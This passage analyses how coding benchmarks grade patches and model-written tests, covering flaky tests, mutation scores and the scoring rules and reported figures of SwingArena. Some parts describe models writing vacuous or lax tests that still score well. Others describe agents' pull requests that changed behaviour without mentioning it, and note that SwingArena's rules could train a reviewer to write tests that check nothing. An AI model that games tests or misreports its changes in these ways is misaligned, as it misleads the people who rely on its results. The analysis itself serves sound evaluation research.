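|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Increasing memory to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, and most of the runs this saved would have failed anyway. Above three times, the model could also use memory-intensive methods, such as installing large packages, which made the task easier. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the score over 227 tasks rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory.

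Anthropic advises treating leads of less than three points with scepticism unless the setups match. It also recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container stops. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version, Buchanan and colleagues raised tight limits so that the reference solution and the tests have at least 1.5 times what they need. This protects correct solutions that resemble the reference, but slower ones can still run out of time.

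These experiments mostly concern the agent's working environment, but resource limits can also cause grading errors. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the test runner for Python tasks could start up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file, then crash and report that no tests had run. For Go tasks, the grader tested the whole repository. Dan and colleagues restricted it to the relevant packages on 253 tasks, which removed failures caused by running out of memory or time. In a benchmark that requires the full pipeline, the same restriction would remove some of the regression checks that justify using a pipeline.

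Some evaluators leave out tasks they cannot run reliably. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. This avoids counting infrastructure failures against the model, but the score no longer covers the full benchmark.

### Many tests and repeated attempts

A small failure rate per test becomes large across a whole suite. Suppose a pipeline runs m tests and each fails by chance with probability p, independently of the others. A sound patch passes only if all of them pass, so it fails with probability

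1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If each of 500 tests independently fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, the probability that a correct patch fails at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 52 tests, close to the number for a typical SWE-bench task, it is about 5%. The extra tests that catch regressions therefore also make a correct patch more likely to fail.

The usual remedy is to rerun a failed pipeline. If the grader accepts a patch that passes any of three runs, it accepts the correct patch with 500 tests about 94% of the time. But retries also help unreliable patches pass. Suppose a patch keeps a value in a variable that two parts of the program can change at once, so it passes only 30% of runs. It fails all three runs about 34% of the time (0.7³), so the grader accepts it about 66% of the time.

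| Rule | Accepts the sound patch | Accepts the defective patch |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 61% | 30% |
| Any pass in three runs | 94% | 66% |
| At least two passes in three | 66% | 22% |
| Three passes in three | 22% | 3% |

None of these rules grades both patches reliably. Rerunning only the failed tests almost eliminates false failures for the sound patch, since the same test would have to fail by chance three times in a row. But the defective patch still gets three chances to pass the test that exposes it.

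Reruns also miss some flaky failures. In Ge and Zhang's data, 29% of the flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the result changed, and some needed as many as 20. For a smaller set of projects, the researchers reran failed jobs up to ten times. They then read the logs of 50 jobs that had failed every time and found that four of them were flaky.

### Baseline runs, quarantine and fixed environments

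When a model's patch passes a test only some of the time, either the patch or the test may be unreliable. Running the same test repeatedly on the golden patch helps to show which. If the test passes 50 times out of 50 with the golden patch and 15 times out of 50 with the model's patch, the model's patch is almost certainly at fault. If it fails about equally often with both, the test is probably at fault.

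Builders can make these baseline runs before any model attempts the task and quarantine the unreliable tests, so their results no longer count. How well this works depends on how the flakiness is distributed across tests. If a single test causes a 39% failure rate, ten baseline runs will expose it more than 99% of the time. If 500 tests each fail once in 1,000 runs, ten baseline runs will expose only about five of them, and removing those leaves the chance of rejecting a sound patch at about 39%. In that case, rerunning individual failures on both patches works better.

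If a flaky test is quarantined, a patch can break whatever that test was checking and still pass. Evaluators should decide which tests to remove before grading, and remove them for every model. Otherwise an evaluator could excuse one model's failure as flaky and count the same failure against another.

A fixed, or pinned, environment prevents many chance failures. For its own tests, described in *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI uses containers with set dependency versions and no network access. This protects against new releases and lost connections. It does not fix a badly timed test, and a test that requires the year 2025 will still fail after 2025 unless the container's clock is also fixed.

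Pinning dependencies can even cause correct patches to fail. Ding and colleagues built offline stores of Go packages from the dependencies that each golden patch uses. They tested the stores on 11 tasks chosen because the golden patch changes a dependency. All 11 golden patches passed, but six of the 15 model-written patches that had passed normally failed. On one task, patches from three models used versions of a library that were missing from the store because the golden patch did not need them.

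All six passed again when the researchers supplied each patch's own dependencies. The team chose tasks where trouble was likely, so 40% is not an estimate of the general rate. In their main sample, switching off the network caused no rejections among the 59 accepted Go patches it could have affected, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The 11 tasks show that a successful run of the golden patch is not enough to validate a pinned environment. Builders also need to run correct patches that solve the task in other ways.

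## Grading tests written by a model

Some benchmarks require the model to write a test instead of a patch. The usual grading rule doesn't work for these, because useless tests also pass on correct code. A vacuous test that calls `parse_duration("1h30m")` without checking the result passes on the broken function, the golden patch and almost anything else. A good test has to fail on faulty code and pass on correct code, so grading it takes at least two runs, one on code known to be faulty and one on code known to be correct.

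### One test on three versions of the code

A benchmark built from old issues has two such programs: the original code, which contains the bug, and the code with the golden patch. Adding the code with a candidate patch, which may or may not be correct, gives eight possible combinations of pass and fail results.

| Original code | Golden patch | Candidate patch | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
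| Fail | Pass | Pass | The test reproduces the bug, and the candidate fixes it for the tested input |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | The candidate is wrong, or the test demands a detail of the golden patch |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | The test and the candidate share a misreading of the issue |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The test is broken, or it demands something that neither patch does |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The test is vacuous, or it checks behaviour unrelated to the bug |
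| Pass | Pass | Fail | The candidate breaks something that used to work |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The test expects the buggy result, and the candidate still gives it |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | The test expects the buggy result, and both patches change it |

A flaky check can produce any of these rows by chance, so the runs need repeating.

For the input "1h30m", the original `parse_duration` returns 60 and the golden patch returns 90. A wrong candidate might add 1 and 30 without converting the hour to minutes, and return 31.

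| Test | Original code | Golden patch | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1h30m" gives 90 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "1h30m" does not give 60 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "1h30m" gives 60 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| "45m" gives 45 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Imports `split_parts`, a helper that only the golden patch adds | Fail | Pass | Fail |

If a model runs the old function and copies its output into an assertion, it writes the test that expects 60, which treats the buggy output as correct. Pass/fail results alone can't distinguish the test that expects 90 from the test that imports `split_parts`, even though the import doesn't check durations.

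### Failures that have nothing to do with the bug

The `split_parts` test fails on the original code because the test file does not load, as happened with the `to_bool` import in attrs. In a compiled language such as Java, a call to a nonexistent method stops the whole file from compiling. A grader that checks only exit codes would also count this as a useful failure.

In *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) sorted 435 unsuccessful model-written tests by cause and found that many failed for mechanical reasons. In a task from the Python library Astropy, the test program stopped at startup because it did not recognise a command-line option. In a Matplotlib task, the command pointed to a missing test file.

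Running the test on the golden patch exposes most such mistakes, because a test with a typo or a missing file fails there too. Without a golden patch, someone has to look at the error. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used generated tests to help a weaker model review patches that had no trusted test. They kept a test only if it failed on the unpatched code because the expected behaviour was missing, not because of a setup or environment problem. The distinction also matters in SwingArena, where one model writes tests meant to break another model's patch.

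A test can also load properly but check the wrong thing. Suppose the golden patch makes `parse_duration("abc")` raise an error with the message "unknown duration: abc", and a test requires exactly those words. The test fails on the original code and passes on the golden patch, but it rejects a correct patch whose message is "cannot read duration: abc". A model writing tests without seeing the golden patch would rarely guess the wording, but the test generator in SWE-ABS had seen the patch and wrote some tests of this kind.

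Grading against a single golden patch can also reject a valid test. In one task from the xarray library, a model's test listed two dimension names in the opposite order from the fixed code. The test failed on the golden patch and got no credit, although Filippelli and colleagues considered it logically correct.

### Fail-to-pass and change coverage

*SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reverses the roles of patches and tests in SWE-bench. The model writes tests from the issue and the original code, without seeing the golden patch that the grader will use. The tests succeed if at least one goes from failing to passing when the grader applies the golden patch, and none fails afterwards. The benchmark has 1,983 tasks. It excludes another 311 because the developers' own tests did not pass reliably on the golden patch.

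They also report change coverage, the share of the golden patch's lines that the new tests run. Let R be the number of executable lines that the golden patch removes and A the number it adds. Let r be the number of removed lines that the new tests run on the original code, and a the number of added lines that they run on the fixed code. Then

change coverage = (r + a) / (R + A)

In SWT-Bench, a line counts towards r or a only if the new tests make it run more often than the existing test suite does.

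Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues (2024) combine the two measures in *TDD-Bench Verified*, which has 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The name refers to test-driven development, the practice of writing tests before the code. The score for a task is

score = 100 × fail-to-pass × change coverage

where fail-to-pass is 1 if at least one submitted test fails on the original code and all of them pass on the golden patch, and 0 otherwise. The grader runs only the tests that the model submitted, so it has no existing coverage to subtract.

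Suppose the golden patch for `parse_duration` removes two lines and adds six, one of which handles empty text. A test that parses "1h30m" runs both removed lines and five of the added ones, so its change coverage is 7/8. If the test expects 90, it scores 87.5. If it has no assertion, it passes on both versions and scores 0. If it only checks that the answer is not 60, it also scores 87.5, because it runs the same lines and still fails before the patch and passes after it.

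Ahmed and colleagues found that model-written tests that met the fail-to-pass criterion covered more than 90% of the changed lines, while the others covered less than 60%. Coverage of the changed lines therefore adds little once a test has met the criterion. It is more useful for telling failures apart, since a test that reached the changed code is closer to success than one that missed it.

Scores for model-written tests have risen quickly. In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues' Auto-TDD had a fail-to-pass rate of 21.7% on a 276-task subset of SWT-Bench, ahead of 19.2% for the best earlier system. Their highest rate on TDD-Bench Verified was 23.6%, with GPT-4o. By 2026, the open-source agent OpenHands reached 62.4% on SWT-Bench Verified with GPT-5-mini, according to Filippelli and colleagues. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), a system using the same model reached 78.9% on tasks that SWT-Bench shares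 with SWE-bench Verified. It wrote a test before any fix, then tightened the test over several rounds.

### Tests that reproduce the bug and accept wrong fixes

A higher fail-to-pass rate does not necessarily mean that the tests can tell correct patches from wrong ones. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* compares three tests for a bug in SymPy, all of which fail on the original code. The bug left out brackets around certain denominators when SymPy printed a formula, which changed the formula's meaning. A rigorous test requires the exact correct output for two formulas. A lax test requires only that the output differ from the known wrong text, so it also accepts a patch that rewrites the formula to avoid the problem but leaves the faulty type check in place. A misaligned test requires the rewritten formula, so it accepts that wrong patch and rejects the golden one.

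To measure how often laxity matters, the researchers had a model alter golden patches in ways that imitate plausible mistakes, such as hiding the symptom or handling only the reported input. They then calculated the share of altered patches that passed the generated test but failed the developers' test. The median share was about 20%. They called fail-to-pass tests with a share below the median rigorous and the rest lax. They also gave each test to a repair agent running GPT-5-mini and compared its success on the same tasks with and without the test.

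| Kind of test | Tests | Bugs fixed without the test | Bugs fixed with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

Tests in both groups get full marks under the fail-to-pass criterion, but only the rigorous ones helped the agent. The groups are equal in size because they were split at the median, so this does not mean that half of all such tests are lax in an absolute sense.

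A model that writes both the patch and the test tends to make the same mistake in both. When one agent wrote both, it got both wrong in 19.9% of tasks, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. Passing a test written by the same model is therefore weaker evidence that a patch is correct than passing an independent test.

A stricter way to grade a test is to run it on many patches already known to be correct or incorrect. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, which has 619 tasks and 82,579 patches besides the golden ones. The best configuration's tests reproduced the bug in 59.29% of tasks, but they also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in only 9.21% of tasks.

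Because of the all-or-nothing rule, that result may understate how good the tests are. The collection has about 133 patches per task. If a set of tests had an independent 98% chance of judging each patch correctly, it would judge all 133 correctly only about 7% of the time. The labels come from the source benchmarks' own tests, so a generated test also loses credit when it rejects a wrong patch that those tests accepted.

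### Mutation testing

Mutation testing needs no collection of patches. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, and puts one small fault in each. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the correct program and fails on the mutant. Some mutants are equivalent, meaning that the change never affects the program's behaviour, and no fair test can kill them. If M is the number of mutants that compile, E the number of equivalent ones and K the number killed, then

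mutation score = K / (M − E)

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) recommends removing duplicates as well, since several copies of one fault would count it several times.

A correct version of the car park function is:

```python
def parking_fee(minutes):
    if minutes <= 60:
        return 2
    extra_hours = (minutes - 1) // 60
    return 2 + extra_hours
```

The table shows four mutants and two tests, one asserting a fee of 2 for 45 minutes and the other a fee of 3 for 90 minutes.

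| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| `return 2` becomes `return 3` | The 45-minute test kills it |
| `2 + extra_hours` becomes `2 - extra_hours` | The 90-minute test kills it |
| `minutes - 1` becomes `minutes` | Survives |
| `<= 60` becomes `< 60` | Survives |

The mutant without the "- 1" has the same fault as the earlier version of the function, so a test that expects 3 euros for 120 minutes would kill it. The mutant with `< 60` is equivalent to the original because it sends a 60-minute stay to the last two lines, which also return 2. The two tests score 2/3 if the grader excludes it and 2/4 if it does not. Adding the 120-minute test raises these scores to 3/3 and 3/4. If all the tests only checked that the fee was above zero, they would run every line but kill no mutants.

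No tool can recognise every equivalent mutant, so an uncorrected score may have a ceiling below 100% that differs from program to program. The score also depends on the choice of mutants. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) found that models that wrote mutants without seeing the tests produced many trivial faults that existing assertions caught. Easy mutants like these raise the score of any test suite.

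Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) avoid equivalent mutants in *TestSuiteBench* by keeping only mutants that at least one reference test kills. The benchmark has 165 applications with an average of 74 mutants each. The agent gets a detailed specification and must write a full test suite without seeing the program. Before calculating the mutation score, the grader removes every test that fails on the reference program, because a test that always fails would kill every mutant.

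| Model | Tests that pass on the reference program | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly the same share of valid tests, but Opus killed far more mutants. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and a mutant ignored all but the first. The Opus test checked two paths and caught the fault, while the Sol test checked only one. Opus wrote nearly as many tests as the reference suites contain, and Sol wrote about a fifth as many.

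Misunderstanding the specification explains little of the shortfall, since programs that Opus and Astra wrote from the same specifications passed about 92% of the reference tests. However, Egashira and colleagues deliberately made the mutants hard to catch by refining each one to break a single requirement, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. A suite that scores 55% here could still catch most faults that break a whole feature.

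Mutation testing also needs a correct starting program. If a grader mutated the original `parse_duration`, it would have to discard the test that expects 90, because that test fails before any mutation. It would keep the test that expects 60 and reward it for killing mutants. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined 101,123 tests that 11 models wrote for Java code with known bugs. Coverage and mutation scores helped to compare models when the models received correct code. When the code contained the bug that the tests were supposed to find, coverage became unreliable and mutation testing did not apply. A benchmark based on bug reports should therefore mutate the golden patch.

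### Tests that agents submit to real projects

Outside benchmarks, there is often no golden patch to compare against, so researchers have looked for other signs of quality. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, June 2026) examined tests that five coding agents had submitted to 2,807 GitHub repositories. The study combined all of a pull request's changes to the same test file, which gave 86,156 patches, and searched the added lines for the assertion patterns of common test frameworks.

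The researchers found weak or no explicit expected results in 80.2% of the patches. Weak patterns include checking only that a result exists, that a condition is true, or that the code called a particular function. Strong patterns include comparing a result with a value or checking for a specific error. When two of the researchers labelled a sample of 384 patches by hand, the program's category matched theirs in 86.7% of cases.

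The program analyzed only added lines, so a patch that changes a test's setup counts as weak even if the file already has good assertions. The 80.2% is therefore not the share of the agents' tests that check nothing. New test files are better evidence because the patch contains the whole file. The share of new files with strong patterns ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The overall figure depends heavily on Codex, which opened 65% of the pull requests. The data end in July 2025.

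The patterns also don't check whether the expected value is right. They count a test as strong even if it wrongly requires "1h30m" to give 60. They also count a test as weak if it checks that a validity function returns true for "45m", although true is the correct result.

The study had no human comparison group, and a later one casts doubt on the idea that agents' tests are more likely than people's to lack an oracle. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared 114,134 merged pull requests within 391 Java repositories. The odds that added tests had an oracle were 1.71 times as high when an agent had taken part. This study covers only merged changes in one language, and a test with an oracle can still be incorrect.

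For *Merged, Not Measured* (September 2026), Qi, Li and colleagues took 30 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to make software faster and had changed a test. They ran each pull request's tests on the code before and after the change. The tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they passed unchanged. Only two of the 30 pull requests had tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow.

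In another example from the study, Copilot added a test to the build tool Rsbuild that required a function to process 100 paths within 100 milliseconds. The old code also passed the test because it took only about 41 microseconds, less than 1/2,000 of the limit. A test can also fail on slow code and still be lax. In a pull request for the scheduling program Cal.com, the agent reported a drop in running time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds and set a limit of 2 seconds. That limit would catch a return to the old code, but not a change that made the new code 20 times slower.

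A test that passes on the old code is not always faulty. A speed improvement should leave results unchanged, so a test that confirms this should pass both before and after the change. Only nine of the 30 pull requests had tests with a performance assertion. The tests in the 17 cases would not reveal a missing speed-up, but this does not mean they are vacuous. The researchers also chose changes they could build and time, so 17 out of 28 is not an estimate of the rate among agents' pull requests in general.

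The tests also did not reliably catch broken behaviour. The researchers generated further tests and found that 14 of the 30 changes altered behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. For example, a faster search in a Java library no longer found a key if the keys had been inserted in descending order. Yet the median pull request's own tests ran 89% of the changed lines, so a score based on change coverage would have rated most of the pull requests' tests highly.

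### What each score rewards

| Way to score a test | What it rewards | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on the golden patch | Agreement with the accepted fix | A test with no assertion |
| Fails on the original code | Any reaction to the old version | A typo, a missing file or a failed import |
| Fail-to-pass | Reproducing the bug | A lax assertion, or a detail of the golden patch |
| Change coverage | Running the changed lines | Running them without checking the result |
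| Mutation score | Detecting many small faults | Trivial mutants, or a test that copies all the program's output |
| Agreement with labelled patches | Accepting different correct fixes and rejecting wrong ones | Patches with wrong labels |
| Assertion patterns | Stating an expected result | A wrong expected result |

Fail-to-pass works best as an entry requirement because it takes little compute and removes most broken or irrelevant tests. Mutants of the golden patch can then separate rigorous tests from lax ones. In the `parse_duration` example, TDD-Bench Verified would give the same score to the test that expects 90 and the test that only rules out 60. A mutant that returns 31 would distinguish them, since it would fail only the first.

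Neither measure penalises a test for being too specific. A test that records every word the program prints will kill almost any mutant that changes the output, so graders also need to run each test on several correct patches written in different ways.

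## Points for passing and failing in SwingArena

In SwingArena, one model (the submitter) writes a patch for a real issue, and another (the reviewer) writes tests meant to break it. The results of the project's CI pipeline determine which model gets the points. Xu and colleagues presented the benchmark at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Its 400 evaluation issues, 100 each in C++, Go, Python and Rust, come from a pool of about 2,300.

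In SwingArena, the standard for submitters changes with the opponent, unlike in a benchmark with a fixed test suite. A submitter can therefore score well because its patches are good or because the reviewer's tests are bad.

### From an issue to ten rounds

For each task, SwingArena first runs the pipeline on the original code and on the golden patch to get reference results. The submitter then receives the issue and up to 16 pieces of code, which a search tool picks from at most five files. The submitter returns a list of edits and an explanation of the cause.

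The reviewer receives the issue, the code and the submitted patch, along with hints about which parts of the code changed most and instructions to aim its tests at the logic of the fix. Xu and colleagues print a sample prompt with an instruction to write fewer than ten tests. The prompt does not include the golden patch, so the reviewer must infer from the issue how a correct fix would behave.

Two models play ten rounds, each submitting in five and reviewing in five. They get feedback from CI between rounds, but Xu and colleagues do not explain what the models see. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so a model gives nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. Without new information, the later rounds would mostly repeat the earlier ones.

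A reviewer's test must compile and pass on the golden patch, leave production code and existing tests unchanged, stay within a line limit, avoid sources of random results, and follow the project's style rules. SwingArena rejects a test that breaks any of these rules, and the reviewer forfeits its reward. The rules stop a reviewer from winning with a typo or by damaging the program, but they don't require a test to check anything, so a vacuous test could satisfy all of them. The paper does not give the line limit or explain how SwingArena detects random results.

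One of the paper's sample tests shows why such rules are needed. It was written for an issue in which Ollama, a program for running language models, prints "not found" twice when a user asks for a model that doesn't exist. The submitter's patch edits a different error message, about incompatible versions, and the reviewer's test compares a returned error with the exact text of that message. The test's description says it checks that the error appears only once, but the test doesn't check the program's output. As printed in the paper, the test also would not compile, because it declares an unused variable, which Go does not allow.

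### Two versions of the scoring rules

Xu and colleagues describe the scoring in the main text and again in an appendix, as Algorithm 1. The two versions give different results.

In SwingArena's main text, the submitter gets +1 if its patch passes every test, including the reviewer's, and −1 otherwise. The reviewer gets +1 if the submitted patch fails its test and −1 if the golden patch fails it. The text gives no score for a test that both patches pass. It is unclear whether a test that both patches fail earns the reviewer −1 or a net 0, whether a rejected test earns the reviewer 0 or −1, and whether a rejected test can still count against the submitter.

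Algorithm 1 awards points in three steps:

1. The pipeline runs on the patch. If it fails, the submitter loses a point.
2. The pipeline runs on the test. If the test does not expose a "meaningful flaw", the reviewer loses a point.
3. The pipeline runs on the patch and test together. If it passes, the submitter gains a point. If it fails, the reviewer gains one.

The algorithm does not refer to the golden patch or define what counts as a meaningful flaw, and it continues to the later steps even after the patch has failed.

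To compare the two versions, suppose a reviewer could write any of four tests for `parse_duration`. A vacuous test checks nothing. A revealing test checks that "2h15m" gives 135. An over-strict test requires the golden patch's exact error message for "abc". An invalid test checks that "2h15m" gives 215, so the golden patch fails it too.

These tests are run on three patches, all of which word the error message differently from the golden patch. The sound patch adds up the parts of a duration correctly. The patch with a hidden fault recognises only the exact text "1h30m", but passes the project's existing checks. The broken patch has the same fault and also crashes on empty text, so it fails an existing test.

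The first table is based on the main text and on the assumptions that a test that passes on both patches scores 0, and that when a test fails on the golden patch, the reviewer loses a point and the submitter's score doesn't change. Each cell gives the submitter's score, then the reviewer's.

| Test | Sound patch | Hidden fault | Broken patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | +1, 0 | +1, 0 | −1, 0 |
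| Revealing | +1, 0 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Over-strict | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Invalid | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | −1, −1 |

The next table follows Algorithm 1 without the quality rules. It assumes that a test exposes a flaw whenever the test itself fails on the submitted patch.

| Test | Sound patch | Hidden fault | Broken patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Revealing | +1, −1 | 0, +1 | −1, +1 |
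| Over-strict | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Invalid | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | −1, +1 |

Under Algorithm 1, when a patch is correct, the reviewer loses a point for writing a good test and gains one for writing an unfair test. The quality rules would reject an unfair test that is invalid, but not one that is too strict, because it passes on the golden patch.

The reviewer can also earn a point for a failure that its test did not cause. The vacuous test scores −1 against the other two patches because it exposes nothing. Against the broken patch it scores 0, because the existing test for empty text makes the combined run fail, and the point this gives the reviewer cancels the deduction. If step 2 also uses the result of the whole pipeline, there is no deduction and the vacuous test scores +1 against the broken patch.

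### How an opponent changes the score

Weak reviewers raise submitters' scores. Suppose all of a submitter's patches pass the project's existing checks, a share w of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share r of the wrong ones without rejecting any correct ones. Under the main text's rules, the submitter's average score is

1 − 2wr

A submitter that is wrong 40% of the time averages 0.80 against a reviewer that catches 25% of its mistakes, while a submitter that is wrong 20% of the time averages 0.64 against a reviewer that catches 90%. The weaker submitter scores higher because its reviewer catches fewer mistakes.

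The paper leaves unclear whether the pipeline includes the tests that the developers added with their fix. If it doesn't, the effect may be larger, because only the reviewer's test could stop a patch that changes nothing from winning.

A tester's score also depends on its opponent. *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) scored a model by the share of programs its tests caught. The score fell from 0.626 to 0.375 after the model that wrote the programs was trained, because the programs had become harder to catch, not because the tester had got worse.

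Tests that are too strict reject correct patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the web server Caddy, which failed to start when a setting listed more than one network address. A model's test for this bug failed on the original code and passed on the golden patch. But it also required an error when the setting was empty, which was not part of the issue, so it rejected a correct patch. In SwingArena, a test like this could pass the quality rules and take a point from a submitter whose patch is correct. The same test also accepted an incorrect patch because it ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check.

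SwingArena gives a reviewer a point for a failed patch, which can also favour the less accurate of two reviewers. On the tasks that Lu and colleagues assembled, tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of incorrect patches but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of incorrect patches and accepted 76.5% of correct ones. If half of all patches were correct, Opus's tests would judge 75% of them correctly and Sol's 69%. But Sol's tests could fail as many as 69% of the patches, compared with 49% for Opus's. Some of Sol's tests fail on the golden patch, and the penalty for that would narrow Sol's lead in points.

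Chance failures can also earn a reviewer points, depending on how SwingArena treats rejected tests. Suppose a test fails at random with probability p, whatever the code does. The reviewer earns a point if the test passes on the golden patch and then fails on the submission, which happens with probability p(1 − p). If a test that fails on the golden patch scores zero, the average score is p(1 − p), which reaches 0.25 when the test fails half the time. If it loses the reviewer a point, the average is p(1 − p) − p, or −p², so random failure never raises the score. The rule against nondeterministic tests should catch many such cases, but fragile tests still caused some of the failures that Xu and colleagues sampled.

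### When a vacuous test scores better

A demanding test can catch more faults, but it is also more likely to demand something the golden patch doesn't do. Suppose a quarter of submitted patches are faulty. Against a faulty patch, a demanding test has a 65% chance of failing the patch and passing on the golden one. Its overall chance of a valid point is therefore 0.25 × 0.65, or 16.25%. Suppose it also has a 25% chance of failing on the golden patch, which costs a point. If a test that passes on both patches scores 0, the demanding test's average score is

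0.1625 − 0.25 = −0.0875

A vacuous test does better because it always scores 0. With these figures, the demanding test has the higher average score only if more than 38% of submissions are faulty (0.25/0.65). As submitters improve, writing useful tests becomes a worse strategy.

The same demanding tests could still be useful for choosing between programs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, analyse a system that runs many generated tests and selects the program that passes the most. Let α be the chance that a test fails on the reference program. Let δ be the chance that a test passes on the reference and fails on a wrong program, taking whichever wrong program is hardest to catch. If the tests are independent, δ is greater than α and at least one of N programs is correct, the chance of selecting a wrong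 program after K tests is at most

(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)²/2)

In the example, δ is 0.65 and α is 0.25. With one correct program, one wrong program and 40 tests, the limit is about 4%. The tests lose points in SwingArena because most submissions are correct, which leaves few faults to find.

Under SwingArena's scoring, a reviewer whose tests check nothing can rank above one whose tests are useful but sometimes wrong. SwingArena doesn't train its models on these points, so the scoring doesn't teach them to write vacuous tests. However, Xu and colleagues have set aside the roughly 1,900 issues outside the evaluation set for future training, and training a reviewer on those issues with the same scoring rules could teach it to do so.

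### What the published win rates measure

Xu and colleagues report three main figures for each pair of models:

- **Submitter CI pass rate**: the share of the project's checks that the patch passes, excluding the reviewer's tests, averaged over tasks.
- **Reviewer CI pass rate**: the share of the reviewer's tests that pass on the golden patch, averaged over tasks.
- **Win rate**: the share of battles in which the patch passes all checks, including the reviewer's tests, and "agrees with the golden fix".

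The paper does not specify how SwingArena judges agreement with the golden fix. An appendix includes a prompt for a model to judge whether two patches are functionally equivalent, but the paper does not specify whether that judgment affects the win rate. The paper also uses "battle" for both a single round and a set of ten, so the win rate's denominator is unclear.

The four main models date from 2024, and the benchmark's website, *Swing-Arena* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), gives a release date of 5 June 2025. The ranking of models is now out of date, but the results are still useful for checking what the scores measure. In the table, rows are submitters and columns are reviewers. Each cell gives the win rate, with the submitter pass rate in brackets.

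| Submitter | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.97 (0.68) | 0.90 (0.55) | 0.94 (0.55) | 0.94 (0.55) |
| Claude | 0.89 (0.55) | 1.00 (0.62) | 0.96 (0.55) | 0.90 (0.54) |
| Gemini | 0.94 (0.55) | 0.96 (0.56) | 0.91 (0.63) | 1.00 (0.64) |
| DeepSeek | 0.95 (0.55) | 0.95 (0.55) | 0.96 (0.64) | 0.96 (0.66) |

All submitters won between 0.89 and 1.00 of their battles, a narrow range that makes them hard to tell apart. Xu and colleagues credit GPT-4o with an advantage as a submitter because it won at least 0.90 against every reviewer, but Gemini won at least 0.91 and DeepSeek at least 0.95. Across all four reviewers, GPT-4o and Claude both averaged 0.94, Gemini 0.95 and DeepSeek 0.96. If each pairing covered the 400 tasks once, a win rate near 0.94 would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

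The table provides little evidence that self-play, where a model reviews its own patches, is different. The average win rate was 0.96 in self-play and 0.94 otherwise, and Gemini did worst against itself. The paper interprets the high win rates in self-play as strong internal consistency, but they could equally reflect weak tests, since a model that writes both the patch and the test tends to make the same mistake in both.

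The submitter pass rates are harder to explain. If a win requires passing all the project's checks, and both rates cover the same tasks, a submitter's pass rate cannot be lower than its win rate. But against Claude, GPT-4o has a pass rate of 0.55 and a win rate of 0.90. The two rates must have different denominators, or the win rate must measure something other than what its definition states.

The submitter pass rate also changes with the reviewer, although its definition excludes the reviewer's tests. GPT-4o's rate was 0.68 with itself as reviewer and 0.55 with each of the other models. Feedback between rounds might have led it to write different patches, but the paper does not give this explanation.

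The figures themselves suggest one explanation. In all 16 pairings, to two decimal places,

win rate = 1 − reviewer pass rate + submitter pass rate

For GPT-4o against Claude, the reviewer pass rate is 0.65, and 1 − 0.65 + 0.55 is 0.90. This pattern would appear if the submitter pass rate in practice included the reviewer's tests, and the submitter lost only when the golden patch passed and its own patch failed. GPT-4o would then have passed in 55% of its battles against Claude, lost 10%, and also won the remaining 35%, in which both patches failed. This is an inference from rounded figures, and Xu and colleagues do not describe such a rule. The formula also fits only one of the eight rows in their table of open-source models, but that table's labels may contain mistakes, because the four rows labelled as self-play list a different model as the reviewer.

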